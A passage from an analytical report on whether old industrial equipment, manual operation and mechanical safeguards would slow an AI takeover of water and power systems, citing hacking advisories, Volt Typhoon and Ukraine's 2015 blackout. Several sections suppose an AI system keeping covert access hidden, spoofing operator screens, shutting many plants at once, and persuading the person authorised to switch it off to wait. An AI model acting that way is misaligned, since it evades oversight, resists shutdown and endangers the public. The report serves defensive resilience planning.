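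The agencies had seen the hackers search for exposed controllers and use AI to write attack scripts that resembled ordinary monitoring software. The hackers had also read data from controllers and written data to them, possibly as a test. The agencies judged that the hackers were probably gathering information and developing tools to cause physical effects later. The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" this work required, which agrees with the laboratory tests of AI models.

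The agencies did not report any physical effects. Their advisory lists only possible ones, including damaged equipment and interference with safety systems. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing. As far as the agencies reported, the hackers had not yet reached disruption, one of the three levels of physical power.

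Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, expects that to change. He told Greig that the activity was "the first half of an effects operation" and that the second half would take little effort. Frenos sells security testing, so he has a commercial interest in the warning. His argument is sound for disruption, because an intruder who can already write to a controller needs to do little more to stop a pump, but steering the process would take much more work.

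Nobody has published a count of the owners who don't know their controllers are exposed. The agencies wrote that owners who give outside firms remote access "may not realize" it. Proctor went further, saying the agencies had acknowledged that most users of these controllers don't know.

The agencies' list includes both current and discontinued equipment, so age is not what makes a controller a target.

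On 5 December, the FBI issued a broader warning that hackers had been running "SI-enabled" campaigns since at least October against organisations worldwide in several critical infrastructure sectors (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). SI stands for "super intelligence", the term a presidential order requires federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The FBI was referring to people using today's AI tools, not a rogue superintelligence.

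This warning adds little direct evidence about control equipment. The FBI gave government and law enforcement as examples of sectors, and its advice concerned online applications, cloud services and systems that customers or suppliers use. Skinner reports stolen data and easier break-ins but no effects on machinery. The warning is more relevant to the number of intruders. In November the FBI had described an automated hacking tool, in use since August against energy and manufacturing companies among others, as part of a shift towards attacks that need few people. More attempts to break into office networks give intruders more chances to find the plant drawings and operating records stored there.

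### Volt Typhoon

The best-documented case of intruders hiding in utilities for years is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state. Microsoft first described it publicly in May 2023. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI reported that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. Its victims included communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The agencies were highly confident that it was preparing to disrupt physical services, because its choice of targets didn't fit ordinary espionage.

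One victim was the electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. Its managers did not know about the intrusion until the FBI telephoned them in November 2023. Dragos investigated and found that the intruders had been in the network for more than 300 days and had copied operating procedures and data about the layout of the power grid. The intrusion had begun before Microsoft's announcement and continued for about six months after it.

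An AI system would need to watch roughly a full summer of water demand to learn how a plant with no records operates, and three hundred days is long enough for that. The Littleton intruders had less need to watch because they could copy documents.

Volt Typhoon's intrusions are better evidence about unmonitored networks than about old controllers. The agencies' five-year figure refers to the victims' IT networks, from which an intruder usually can't move a valve. But at one water utility, the intruders spent nine months getting to a position where they could probably have reached treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. Dragos reported in its 2026 review that the group had also reached engineers' workstations at US pipeline companies and copied configuration files and alarm data.

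The group is not known to have disrupted these utilities or taken control of a process. It presumably held back because using its access would have revealed the intrusion. The case therefore shows how long a patient intruder can remain, but not what the group would have managed to do if it had tried.

### Estimating the intrusions nobody has found

Public records of attacks on industrial plants are short, and it is tempting to conclude that attacks are rare. How far the conclusion holds depends on the chance that an intrusion ever comes to light. If *R* intrusions are on record and a share *p* of all intrusions gets into the record, the true number *N* is roughly

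N = R / p

Suppose the record contains 20 intrusions, and that owners detect between 10% and 50% of all intrusions and report every one they detect. Then the true number is between 20 / 0.5 = 40 and 20 / 0.1 = 200. If owners report only half of the intrusions they detect, the range doubles to between 80 and 400. These percentages are illustrative, because nobody knows the detection rate for industrial plants.

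A single detection rate also hides the difference between loud and quiet intrusions. Suppose the record includes 95% of attacks that stop a process, but only 5% of intrusions in which someone merely watches. If it lists 95 of the first kind and five of the second, about 100 of each actually occurred. A reader of the record would think that nearly all intruders came to disrupt the plant, when half were only watching. The quiet intrusions matter more in most takeover scenarios, because an intruder has to learn how a plant works before controlling it.

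Finding no intrusions is some evidence that few occurred, but its strength depends on how likely each one was to be discovered. If each quiet intrusion had a 10% chance of discovery, the chance that 30 of them all stayed hidden would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so finding none would be fairly good evidence that there had been fewer than 30. If the chance of discovery were only 1%, all 30 would stay hidden about 74% of the time, and finding none would be very weak evidence. Better monitoring would therefore make the record more informative even if it never stopped an attack.

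People do investigate large-scale physical damage, such as a wrecked turbine or a poisoned town, so the small number of recorded cases is fairly good evidence that hackers rarely cause it. But the record would offer almost no evidence about whether an AI system had gained control of a plant and was running it normally.

### Unwatched access is not control

People who think old infrastructure would slow an AI takeover can accept everything above and still deny that it gives an AI system much power. An intruder with access can send commands, but controlling an industrial process also requires good information about it, which an unmonitored plant may not provide.

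A pumping station might have only one level sensor in the tower and one signal showing whether the pump is on. If the sensor sticks at five metres, a suspicious operator can drive out and check the tower, but a remote intruder would still see five metres as the town ran out of water. An operator on site can also hear a bearing grinding or smell a motor burning, which no sensor reports. An AI system controlling the pump remotely could stop it at any time but would have trouble keeping the town supplied.

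The reply is convincing for small, simple sites, but it fails at plants that have plenty of process sensors and nobody checking the control network. A factory might send 2,000 readings a minute to its historian and keep no record of who logs in. An intruder there would get excellent information about the process without being watched. Volt Typhoon's thefts from Littleton also show that intruders can get much of what they need from office documents, however few sensors the plant has.

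The recent cases fit the reply reasonably well at first sight:

| Case | Time before anyone noticed | Highest level of power reached |
|---|---|---|
| Water attacks, July 2026 | Hours, where reported | Disruption, with altered programs at one organisation |
| British power plant, 2026 | Not public | Disruption |
| AI-assisted activity in the August 2026 advisory | Not public | None reported |
| Campaigns in the FBI warning of December 2026 | Not public | None reported |
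| Volt Typhoon in Littleton | More than 300 days | None |

None of the intruders in the table is known to have steered a process for long. The ones who stayed hidden longest caused no disruption, and those who did cause disruption did not stay hidden. But this pattern would appear even if hidden intruders were able to act, because acting usually gives them away. An intruder who steered a plant gently enough to avoid notice would not be in the table.

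Staying hidden becomes harder as the number of sites grows. Suppose an AI system had quiet access to 100 plants, and each had only a 1% chance a year of discovering it. The chance that none of them had discovered it would be about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) after one year and below 1% after five. One discovery can set off a search everywhere else, as it did in Minnesota, where Braham's officials soon learned from the state's IT teams that other towns had the same problem. Littleton is a reason not to rely on this too much, since a utility with no monitoring may not find an intruder even after others know what to look for.

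An AI system that wanted to run all those water plants would have to keep its access secret until it was ready to rule openly, and would then need people or robots to maintain them. It would need far less for a show of force, because it could wait until it had access to enough sites and then stop them all on the same day. US officials fear Volt Typhoon would do something similar in a war over Taiwan. Poor information about the plants would hardly hinder such a shutdown. The harm would depend largely on how quickly people could get the water flowing again without the controllers.

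## Manual operation, mechanical protection and analogue backups

If an AI system stopped the controllers at hundreds of waterworks on the same day, the towns would depend on whatever still worked without the controllers. People on site could run the pumps by hand. Mechanical devices such as relief valves would keep protecting the equipment even with nobody there. A few plants might also have simple analogue controls in reserve. These three fallbacks do different jobs, though people often lump them together as "going analogue".

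### Running a process by hand

Many pumps have a panel switch marked hand, off and auto. In auto, the PLC starts and stops the pump. In hand, the switch disconnects the PLC from the motor circuit, so an intruder who controls the PLC can't override the switch. An operator at a water tower can then fill it by watching a gauge and stopping the pump when the water reaches eight metres.

On some equipment, though, "manual mode" is only a button on the operator's screen, and the command still goes through the PLC. This is adequate when the automatic program has a fault, but it doesn't help against an intruder who has altered the PLC. After the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* advised owners to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". Such a plan needs switches and valves that work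 with the controller disconnected.

A hand switch helps people recover from an attack but does little to prevent one. An intruder controls the pump until someone notices and switches it to manual. At an unmonitored plant, covert manipulation could therefore continue for months. Hand control also can't repair broken equipment, and it only suits slow processes. An operator can manage a water tower that takes hours to fill, but not a control loop that needs correcting many times a second.

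A valve that has only ever had a handwheel is a much stronger obstacle to an AI system than an automated pump with a hand switch. The system could run the pump for years unless people were free to take back control. The claim that legacy infrastructure would slow an AI takeover should therefore rely on equipment like the valve.

### Relief valves, governors and overflow pipes

In a typical relief valve, a spring holds a disc shut against the pressure inside a tank or boiler. The force on the disc is the pressure multiplied by the disc's area. If the area is 10 square centimetres and the spring pushes with 1,000 newtons, the valve opens at

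1,000 N / 0.001 m² = 1,000,000 pascals, or 10 bar

above the pressure outside. No message over a network can change that figure, because someone has to go to the valve and adjust the spring. A mechanical governor is similar. Weights spin with an engine or turbine, swing outwards as it speeds up, and move a linkage that reduces the supply of steam or fuel. A water tower's overflow pipe is simpler still.

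These devices are close to what Vermeer and Heitzenrater hoped for, because a spring works the same way however intelligent the attacker is. A safety instrumented system has a similar purpose, but it is usually a computer, and the Triton malware reached one.

Each device protects against only one danger. The overflow pipe keeps the tower from overfilling but does not keep it from running dry, and an intruder can still do anything that stays within the devices' limits. Many of these devices also protect equipment by stopping the process or releasing what is inside, so an intruder who tried to wreck a turbine might only shut it down. That could spare the owner months of repairs, but a shutdown is still a disruption and may be enough for a show of force. An AI system that wanted to run the turbine for years would also benefit from the governor's protection.

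Springs corrode and valves stick, so mechanical protection also needs maintenance. Safety engineers often assume that a relief valve fails to open about once in every hundred times it is needed. That rate may be acceptable at one site, but if an attack pushed 200 sites past their pressure limits, about two valves would fail to open.

### Analogue controls as a spare

An analogue backup does the controller's normal job, but more crudely. In the water tower, a float switch could use a relay to start the pump when the level fell to six metres and stop it at eight. This backup has no program to alter, and it keeps the town supplied with water without an operator standing by.

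The float can't coordinate several towers, move pumping to hours when electricity is cheap, or alert the control room to a fault. Somebody also has to install it, test it and keep spare parts. A float switch is easy to replace, but an old relay panel may not be. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* (2024), Ukraine's Soviet-era grid relied on a shrinking number of parts manufacturers, some of which Russia bombed.

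Crews working by hand also need a backup way to talk to one another. Slashdot's *Experts Call For Preserving Copper, Pneumatic Systems As Hedge For Cyber Risk* reports that Emily Frye and Quentin Hodgson of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, argued in 2017 for preserving copper telephone lines and pneumatic water pumps as a hedge against cyberattacks.

| | What it can do | What it can't do | People needed |
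|---|---|---|---|
| Hand operation | Restore a service after people take back control | Stop an intruder nobody has noticed, or run fast processes | Many, on site |
| Mechanical protection | Prevent a particular kind of damage | Keep the service going, or stop misuse within its limits | None at the time |
| Analogue spare | Keep a basic service running | Coordinate sites or report faults | One visit to switch over, then occasional checks |

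### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers remotely opened breakers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine within half an hour of one another, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. One company, Kyivoblenergo, had 30 substations disconnected for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by the SANS Institute and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. The study rates the effect on the national power system as low, because the outage lasted only hours and affected few of Ukraine's customers.

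The attackers had also wiped computers and disabled equipment at substations to slow the repairs. Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*, a law firm's summary of an industry report, says operators had to switch to manual mode to restore power. So hand switching shortened the blackout but did not return the companies to normal. Claims Journal (2016) reported that the affected sites were still running "under constrained operations" more than two months later. Press accounts at the time said workers still had to operate breakers by hand at 16 substations where remote commands no longer got through.

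Hand-operated switches helped the three Ukrainian power companies recover, but automation had made the attack possible, so the usual lesson that Ukraine's old-fashioned grid saved it is only partly right. E-ISAC and SANS note that the companies were attractive targets because they had automated enough of their networks for someone to open breakers remotely. This attack would not have worked on a fully manual grid, but the outage might have lasted longer if the grid had been fully automated, with no local switches.

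Later attacks show the limits of hand switching. In the 2016 attack near Kyiv, operators again closed breakers by hand, but they couldn't see the state of the whole system, which put grid equipment at risk. The Congressional Research Service lists manual control as one of five explanations for Ukraine's resilience to cyberattacks, alongside familiarity with Russian methods, the attackers' mistakes, luck and foreign help. Hand switching was much less use against missiles, because it can't repair destroyed equipment such as transformers. Between 10 October and the end of December 2022, after Russia began bombing substations and power plants on a large scale, the average household was without electricity for a total of five weeks.

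### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

On 19 March 2019, ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries. The company refused to pay. Its smelters kept running close to normal, with more manual work. They could not stop for long, because the metal in a smelter's cells begins to freeze after some hours without power.

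The division that presses aluminium into shapes for windows, cars and other products had more trouble. Its output fell to about half of normal in the first days. After about a week, most of its units were back to 70 or 80%, but the one making building systems was almost at a standstill. Staff worked from printed orders, and some plants reportedly called back retired workers who remembered how to work without computers. The company estimated the cost at 550 to 650 million kroner (about $65 million to $75 million) for the first half of the year.

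This recovery was impressive, but it is limited evidence about an attack on control equipment. The ransomware mainly disabled office computers and servers, which cut off access to orders and production settings. Nobody had reprogrammed the machines to work against their operators. People can replace missing information fairly well from paper records and memory, as long as the machines still respond correctly to their controls.

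### Losing the skill and the people

The retired workers at Norsk Hydro could return because they had learned their jobs before the work was computerised. A plant that automated in 1990 will soon have no such people to call. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983. Operators get little practice because the routine work is automated, but they must take over when something unusual happens, which is when the job is hardest.

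Some of the best evidence on whether manual skills survive long periods of automation comes from pilots. In a 2014 experiment, Stephen Casner of NASA and his colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and handling had mostly survived, even in those who said they seldom practised. They had much more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and deciding what to do next. If plant operators are similar, they will still know how to turn a valve after ten years of automatic running but may be unsure which valve to turn. Printed procedures could make up for some of this if somebody keeps them up to date.

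Yearly drills in manual operation help less than their frequency suggests. A plant with five crews that drills one crew a year reaches each crew only every five years. If 10% of its staff leave each year, only about 59% of a crew (0.9⁵) will still be there for its next drill. Plants could drill more often, but each drill takes experienced people away from other work, and manual operation carries some risk.

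Owners also cut staff because automation lets them. Cavendish, Vermont, has two operators and would need at least six to keep two people on duty around the clock.

### How many sites 150 people can run

Suppose, for illustration, that a region has 200 sites and 150 people trained to run them by hand. If each site needs two people on each of three shifts, the number of sites they can staff is

150 / (2 × 3) = 25

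That is one site in eight, and the other 175 have nobody. Staffing all 200 would take 1,200 people.

Even 25 sites is an overestimate, because it assumes nobody takes a day off. Keeping two people at a site around the clock takes 2 × 24 × 7 = 336 hours of work a week, or 8.4 people working 40 hours each. At that rate, the 150 people can staff only 17 sites. They might work every day through a week-long crisis, but probably not for the two months that Ukraine's electricity companies needed.

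The result is very different if the sites don't need constant attention. Braham's water tower usually holds two days' supply, so a crew could fill it and leave. Suppose all 200 sites are like this, the 150 people work in pairs, and each pair can visit eight sites in a shift, including driving. The 75 pairs can then make 600 visits a day, or three per site. Plymouth's staff probably worked in a similar way when they ran two towers and 14 sewage pumping stations by hand, since keeping two people at each site around the clock would have taken 96 people.

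A bigger water tower may help a water utility more than another dozen trained operators. Electricity is harder to manage by hand, because supply has to match demand from second to second and most grids can store little electricity. Crews can often leave a substation after closing its breakers, but they have to stay at a power station or control room.

Scale affects repairs too. In *Automation, Autonomy & Megacities 2025*, a paper from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, Bochman and Assante (2017) warned that a widespread failure of digital devices could outpace the people who maintain and restore them. They illustrated this with four fictional disasters in big cities, which they considered quite likely by 2025. Nothing on that scale happened, but their point about repair crews doesn't depend on the date. The 2015 attackers hit three companies in Ukraine, and the rest of the country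 could carry on. If an AI system attacked every region at once, no region would have spare crews to send to its neighbours.

### Danzig's paper and the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act

A few people in Washington have argued for deliberately keeping non-digital equipment. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made an influential early case in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014), a paper for the Center for a New American Security. He gave nine recommendations for reducing the risks of America's dependence on digital systems. One was to sacrifice some of the benefits of digital technology to make key systems more secure, according to a summary by the control-system security firm Langner.

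Danzig argues that the risks come from the same features as the benefits. If a control room can open any breaker in the region, staff don't have to drive to each one, but an intruder who gains access can open any of them too. In slides for a talk on the paper, Danzig (2015) advised presuming that critical systems are vulnerable, stripping them of functions they don't need, and adding separate subsystems that use analogue devices and people. He gave no overall cost estimate, but acknowledged that security measures raise costs for defenders as well as attackers, and asked by how much. He also proposed one or two model projects, such as a more robust power system, which could have provided an answer.

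Congress took up a similar idea after the Ukrainian blackout. Senators Angus King and Jim Risch, with two colleagues, introduced the first version of the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in June 2016. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' report on a later version, *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), argues that the blackout could well have been worse, and notes that Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did. A Hoover Institution essay supporting the 2017 version compares a spreading failure to a forest fire. It argues that critical infrastructure needs points where it is deliberately disconnected, just as stopping a fire requires a strip with nothing to burn.

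The Act became law in December 2019 as part of the annual defence bill, which the House passed by 377 votes to 48, according to SecurityWeek. It set up a two-year pilot programme in the national laboratories to evaluate ways of isolating the most critical energy systems, including the use of "analog and nondigital control systems", according to the text published by CustomsMobile. Participation was voluntary for companies, and the Act created no power to regulate them. It authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group. By comparison, the Department of Energy told the Senate in 2017 that it had invested more than $210 million in cybersecurity research for energy systems since 2010.

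The published results have little to do with analogue equipment. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI-ETF)* lists a searchable guide to more than 75 standards, a model design for electricity control networks, 20 categories of vulnerability, and a national strategy for "cyber-informed engineering", which means designing physical systems with cyberattacks in mind from the start. These may well be useful, but none establishes whether a utility should keep its relays. Information that companies share under the Act is exempt from disclosure, so the pilot could have tested analogue controls without the public learning how they performed.

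The strategy has had a modest following. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Engineering a Cyber-Informed Energy Infrastructure* (2024), by November 2024 the government was working with five utilities to apply the strategy to real projects, and 305 people from 164 organisations had joined its community of practitioners.

### Consequence-driven engineering

Idaho National Laboratory's own method, called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, has gone further in practice. It assumes that a skilled attacker will get in. A company first decides which outcomes it can't allow, then studies the systems involved and how an attacker might use them. Finally, it makes engineering changes that block those outcomes or limit the damage. A change might be a mechanical device or a manual step, if either works better than software.

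The laboratory began the work in 2016 with $300,000 and first tried it with Florida Power and Light, a large electricity company. Oberhaus (2025), in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, an article for the laboratory's own website, calls the trial a success. The article reports more than $40 million in federal funding since 2018, more than 35 engagements with utilities and defence sites, and licences to 11 companies. That is about $1.1 million per engagement, though the money also paid for training and development.

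Participating companies must also commit staff time. An engagement lasts nine to twelve months and involves six to twelve people, whose combined work equals that of one or two full-time staff, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021). At an assumed $200,000 per person per year, the staff time would cost $150,000 to $400,000, excluding any new equipment. A large electricity company can easily afford this. In Cavendish, an engagement could occupy the town's entire water staff for most of a year.

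The strongest reason to think the method can scale is that most equipment doesn't need the treatment. In one engagement, a natural gas company and the laboratory looked for ways a cyberattack could cut the gas supply to power stations. They started with thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed the threat to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices. It is feasible to protect a handful of sites with physical measures, even where 150 people could never staff every site.

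This approach is much better suited to preventing a catastrophe than a takeover. It starts from events that the owner wants to prevent, such as an explosion or a regional blackout. An AI system quietly running the compressors as usual would cause no such event, so the physical protections would never act. The engagements also cover only a small part of the country's infrastructure, and an AI system could target the rest instead.

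### Proving that people can still take over

AI already runs parts of some industrial plants. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system control a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, for 35 days while the plant's separate safety systems stayed in place. One proposal from the AI safety community would require operators to show that their staff can run the plant safely for 72 hours without such a system before they rely on it.

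A plant would need written conditions for switching the AI off, and someone on every shift with the authority to do it. The plant would also set a deadline, perhaps 30 minutes, for bringing the process back within safe limits by hand, and use simulations or drills to test whether staff could meet it. After a failure, the AI would return first as an adviser, while people kept running the plant. US advice already includes a weaker version of this. Industrial Cyber's *CISA warns ICS, OT operators in wake of WhisperGate malware attacks* reports that in January 2022 CISA told operators to test their manual controls in case their networks became unavailable or untrustworthy. The newer proposal adds a time limit and a pass-or-fail standard.

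Shutting down a single chemical plant is often safer than running it by hand for three days, as chemical companies might argue. Its safety systems can bring a unit to a safe state within seconds or tens of seconds, and most customers can wait for products such as solvents. The argument is much weaker if the plant makes chlorine for drinking water, or if every plant in a region has to shut down at once. A sensible rule would let operators prove they can shut down safely instead of proving they can run by hand for three days, unless people urgently depend on the product.

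The drills could also cause the kind of accident they are meant to prevent. A unit is harder to control while it is switching between modes, and a tired crew might make mistakes that the AI would not. Simulators avoid this danger, but crews can only rehearse the events that the designers thought to include. A company that knows when a drill is coming might put its best crew on duty, so an inspector would learn more from an unannounced drill.

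A 72-hour test may be far too short, since Ukraine's electricity companies were still constrained after two months. In an August 2026 opinion piece in the trade magazine POWER, Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy wrote that infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from cyber incidents. His company sells them equipment and security services, but the Ukrainian case supports his claim about recovery. A three-day test mostly measures skill, while a two-month outage would also test whether there were enough people to fill the shifts.

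The proposal's main weakness as preparation for AI takeover is that it removes only the AI system. During the 72 hours, staff would keep their screens, alarms and ordinary controllers. That is a fair test for an AI that has broken down or given bad advice, but an AI system trying to keep control might also have altered the controllers, and the screens could then show normal readings while the process drifted out of limits. To prepare for that, a plant would have to drill with the controllers disconnected, using local gauges and hand valves, and many newer plants may have too few of either. An AI system might also talk the person authorised to switch it off into waiting another hour.

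## How slowly old equipment is replaced, and how fast it is connected

Local gauges and hand valves help only while a plant still has them. The fourth premise of the brake claim is that owners replace such equipment slowly, and historians and economists have found good reasons to believe this. But an owner can connect a thirty-year-old controller to the internet in an afternoon, so old equipment can stay in service long after it stops being isolated.

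### Why old technology stays in use

The historian David Edgerton complains in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that most histories of technology are histories of invention. He looks instead at what people used, and finds old technology almost everywhere. The German army in the Second World War, remembered for its tanks, relied on more than a million horses. The date of an invention is a poor guide to when it mattered, and an even worse guide to when the technology it replaced disappeared.

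Owners keep old machines partly because the purchase price is a sunk cost, meaning that they can't get it back by scrapping the machine. Suppose an old pump controller costs $3,000 a year to keep running. A new one would cost $1,000 a year to run, plus $60,000 to buy and install. Spread over a 20-year life and ignoring interest, that comes to $4,000 a year in total, so the owner keeps the old one. Someone building a new pumping station would have to buy a controller either way, and would choose the new model.

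Certification makes replacement even less attractive. If the owner must also spend $20,000 to prove that the new controller is safe, the new controller's cost rises to $5,000 a year. Upkeep of the old one could then increase by two thirds before replacement paid off. The old controller passed its tests decades ago and still works. A water tower's pump only has to start when the water falls to six metres and stop when it reaches eight, and a faster processor wouldn't improve that.

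Interdependence is harder to overcome, because no owner can deal with it alone. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David used it to explain the survival of the QWERTY keyboard. Typists had learned QWERTY, so offices bought QWERTY machines, so the next typists learned QWERTY too. The economist Brian Arthur published a mathematical model of such processes in 1989. In a simplified version, a utility values a communication protocol for its own merits and also for its number of users, since a popular protocol has more spare parts and more technicians who know it. Say an old protocol has a merit of 5 and a new one a merit of 8, and every ten other users add one point. If 40 neighbouring utilities use the old protocol and none uses the new one, a utility choosing alone compares

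old protocol: 5 + 40/10 = 9

new protocol: 8 + 0/10 = 8

and stays with the old one. If they all switched together, each would get 8 + 4 = 12. Arthur called this situation lock-in. He showed that small accidents early on can decide which technology wins, and that the winner may be the worse one.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1990 that there was little good evidence that a rival keyboard was faster, so QWERTY may have survived because it was good enough. Both explanations predict that old control equipment will stay in use for a long time. Equipment that stays because it is adequate should be replaced gradually, as units wear out, whereas locked-in equipment can be replaced all at once if a supplier or regulator makes everyone switch together.

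### Floppy disks in nuclear command and air traffic control

SACCS, a US Air Force system, would help carry a president's order to launch nuclear missiles. It ran on a 1970s IBM computer and stored its data on eight-inch floppy disks. The US Government Accountability Office found the disks still in use in 2016, according to *America's Nukes Are Protected by 50-Year-Old Floppy Disks* (Reisinger, 2016). A Pentagon spokeswoman said that year that the system remained in use because it still worked.

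The Pentagon planned to modernise the storage in the US nuclear forces' messaging system by the end of the 2017 financial year. The Air Force replaced the system's floppy disks with solid-state storage in June 2019, according to Insinna's *The US nuclear forces’ Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system*. PC Gamer's *The US Air Force has finally stopped using floppy disks* reported that the 1970s computer would stay for a while.

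Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, whose squadron ran the system, saw its age as protection. "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address," he said (The Washington Times, 2019), referring to the number that identifies a device on the internet or a similar network. Nobody could reach such a system over the internet, but his remark does not hold for old or isolated equipment in general. People carried malware into the isolated plant at Natanz, and some old controllers without IP addresses take commands by radio or telephone. SACCS also had armed guards and vetted staff, which a waterworks with equally old equipment lacks.

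American air traffic control has held on to old technology for longer. In the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe it as stuck with mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising have become obvious. Interdependence explains this better than adequate performance does, because radars, towers and aircraft all have to work together and the service can't close for a refit. In June 2025 the acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration told Congress that the agency would get rid of its floppy disks and paper strips. The government aims to have the new system in place by the end of 2028. Its plan includes fibre, wireless and satellite links at more than 4,600 sites, so the replacement and the new connections will arrive together, whereas in many industrial plants the connections come first.

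### How fast isolation disappears

Edgerton also describes old technologies that people have changed by adding something new. In Bangladesh, boatmen fitted traditional wooden boats with small diesel engines made for irrigation pumps, so the boats no longer depended on wind and muscle. An old controller is changed in a similar way when it is fitted with a new gateway, a small device that translates the controller's messages and passes them to another network. An intruder might then reach a pump control program written in 1995 through a gateway installed last year.

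Owners of old equipment have an extra reason to add such a device, because the nearest technician who understands the equipment may live three hours away. The scarcity of specialists, an obstacle according to the brake claim, therefore encourages owners to connect their equipment.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a region has 1,000 isolated controllers with a mean service life of 25 years, and that each has the same chance of replacement every year whatever its age. Owners then replace them at a steady rate of 1/25, or 4% a year. Suppose they also connect the isolated ones at a steady rate of 10% a year. After ten years, the shares are

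still in service: e^(−0.04 × 10) = e^(−0.4) ≈ 67%

still in service and still isolated: e^(−(0.04 + 0.10) × 10) = e^(−1.4) ≈ 25%

where *e* is about 2.718, the number that describes steady continuous decline. Owners would have replaced about 330 of the original controllers. Another 420 or so would be old and connected, and only about 250 would be old and isolated. A survey that counted old equipment would find two thirds of it still there and could give a very misleading impression of how isolated the region was.

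The rate of connection matters more than the rate of replacement. If owners replaced nothing but kept connecting controllers at 10% a year, 37% would still be isolated after ten years. If they replaced controllers at the usual rate but connected none, 67% would still be isolated. To keep half of them isolated for ten years while replacing at the usual rate, owners would have to limit new connections to about 3% a year. A government that wanted to preserve isolation would therefore achieve more by discouraging unnecessary connections than by paying utilities to keep old machines.

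The 10% connection rate is an assumption, because nobody has measured how fast owners connect isolated equipment. The 25-year life is also longer than the 10 to 15 years NIST gives as usual for OT components. With a mean life of 12.5 years, 45% of the original controllers would still be in use after ten years, and 17% of the original number would be both in use and isolated. A constant connection rate is probably too pessimistic for later years, because owners connect the most useful equipment first and some, like the wastewater operator in Minnesota, refuse on principle. The calculation also treats all connections alike, although a one-way gateway lets readings out without letting commands in.

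### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption

AI tools are a newer reason to connect old machines, and people disagree about how fast owners will adopt the tools. The best-known case for slow adoption is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). It distinguishes the invention of AI methods, the development of products, an organisation's decision to use a product, and the spread of its use through society. Invention can speed up enormously without the other three keeping pace.

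Their main evidence comes from about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still used simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that testing misses. Epic, a health software company, made a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

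They also argue that learning from the real world is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers had to make the cars fairly safe before they could gather more data on real roads. They cite Paul David's work on electrification as an older example. Productivity gains from electric power took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first central power station, because factories had to change their layout and working practices to benefit.

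Water and power companies have similar reasons for caution. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, that caution would also slow an AI takeover, apart from the age of the companies' equipment. An AI system that gains power by having people put it in charge would have to wait for thousands of owners to do so.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked only at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. The group concedes that industry has more barriers, especially where AI requires robots or refitted factories, but it expects AI to help people overcome them by doing some of the engineering and paperwork.

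In their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that having access to AI is different from relying on it. They cited an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The gap between 76% and 12% is largely due to what each survey counted as use. The distinction is just as important at a waterworks, where an engineer can ask a chatbot to explain an alarm without giving it control of a pump.

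One reckless utility could give an AI system a way in, so the boldest owners matter more if access is all it needs. To run a country's water supply with the owners' permission, it would also need the cautious utilities, which are the ones Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

Their argument also applies only to AI that owners choose to install. They acknowledged this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), writing that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They list power grids among the systems that currently lack adequate defences. So slow adoption can delay a takeover that works through official channels, but it is no obstacle to a break-in. It may even help the intruder if it leaves defenders without AI tools that attackers already have.

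*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out where the two camps agree. Both say that AI will spread fairly gradually until systems can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and cheaper, and that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems. The *AI 2027* camp adds that handing over important responsibilities might make sense later, after rigorous proof that the systems are aligned or adequately controlled.

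### AI in the control loop

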